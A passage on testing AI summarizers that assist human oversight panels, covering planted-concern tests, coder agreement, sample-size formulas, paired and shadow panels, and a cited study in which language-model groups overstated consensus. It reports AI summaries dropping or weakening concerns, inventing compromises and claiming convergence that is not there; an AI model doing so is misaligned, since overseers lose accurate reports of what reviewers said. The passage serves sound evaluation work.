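An AI summarizer is easier to test than a panel because it can summarize hundreds of discussions without taking reviewers' time. Checkers list every concern in a transcript before they read the summary. They then mark each concern as kept, weakened or missing, and look for anything the AI added, such as a compromise nobody proposed. They also need to check claims about agreement separately, against the private ratings.

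Two people should do this independently on at least some of the transcripts. When two coders classified messages for Córdova and colleagues, their agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for messages that signalled consensus. If trained people have trouble telling whether a message signals consensus, an AI's statement that "the panel is converging" deserves particular suspicion.

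This test needs only a fairly small sample. If an organization plants a lone concern in each of 175 discussions and no summary omits it, the organization can be 95% confident that the summarizer keeps at least 98.3% of such concerns, the standard worked out earlier for a chain of three summaries. If one summary omits the concern, the organization would need a larger sample to reach the same confidence. It would also need to repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions.

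### How many panels a comparison needs

Good summaries don't guarantee good decisions, so the remaining test is whether panels decide better with the AI than without it. Córdova and colleagues found a rise in correct decisions from 33% to 57%, which is a large effect. The number of groups needed in each condition to detect it is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

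Here p₁ is 0.33, p₂ is 0.57 and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real). The test needs about 67 panels per condition, or 134 in total, which is 670 people with five reviewers per panel. Córdova and colleagues had 46 groups per condition, which gave each comparison only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Detecting a gain half as large would take roughly four times as many panels.

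Few organizations have 134 review panels, and simulated panels are an unreliable substitute. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, AI agents discussed a logic puzzle, starting from the answers that real people had given before their own discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% and 96% of the AI groups in two modes of the same model. On a reworded puzzle, 74% of the AI groups in the stronger reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Simulated reviewers can help find faults in the software, but they can't show how often real reviewers would agree or be right.

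A better alternative is to use a few panels many times. Two panels judge each practice case, one with the AI and one without, and they swap roles from case to case. Comparing decisions on the same case removes the effect of differences in difficulty between cases. If the AI turns a wrong decision into a right one in 27% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 3%, which is the same gain of 24 points, about 39 cases would be enough. Four panels could cover them by judging at most 20 cases each. The reduction in the number of cases depends on the two panels usually agreeing, and disappears if their results on a case are unrelated. The conclusion would also apply only to those four panels, because a panel's decisions are not independent of one another.

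An organization with a single panel can still set a pass mark. If the panel catches all of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate for similar flaws is probably at least 86%. If it catches only 8, something is clearly wrong, even without a control group for comparison. This kind of test can't show whether the AI helped or hurt the panel's performance, though scoring each step separately gives some clues.

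An organization that wants to know what the AI contributes to real decisions can run a shadow panel, a second set of reviewers who assess the same release without the AI. The two panels compare verdicts only after both have voted. There is no answer key to check the verdicts against, but someone should examine every case where the panels disagree before the release goes ahead.

Organizations would have to cooperate to estimate the average effect of AI on oversight panels. If ten of them used the same practice cases, assigned the AI at random and scored the results the same way, each would need 13 or 14 panels. Some would have to borrow staff from outside their review teams to form that many, and all would have to share results that might embarrass them.
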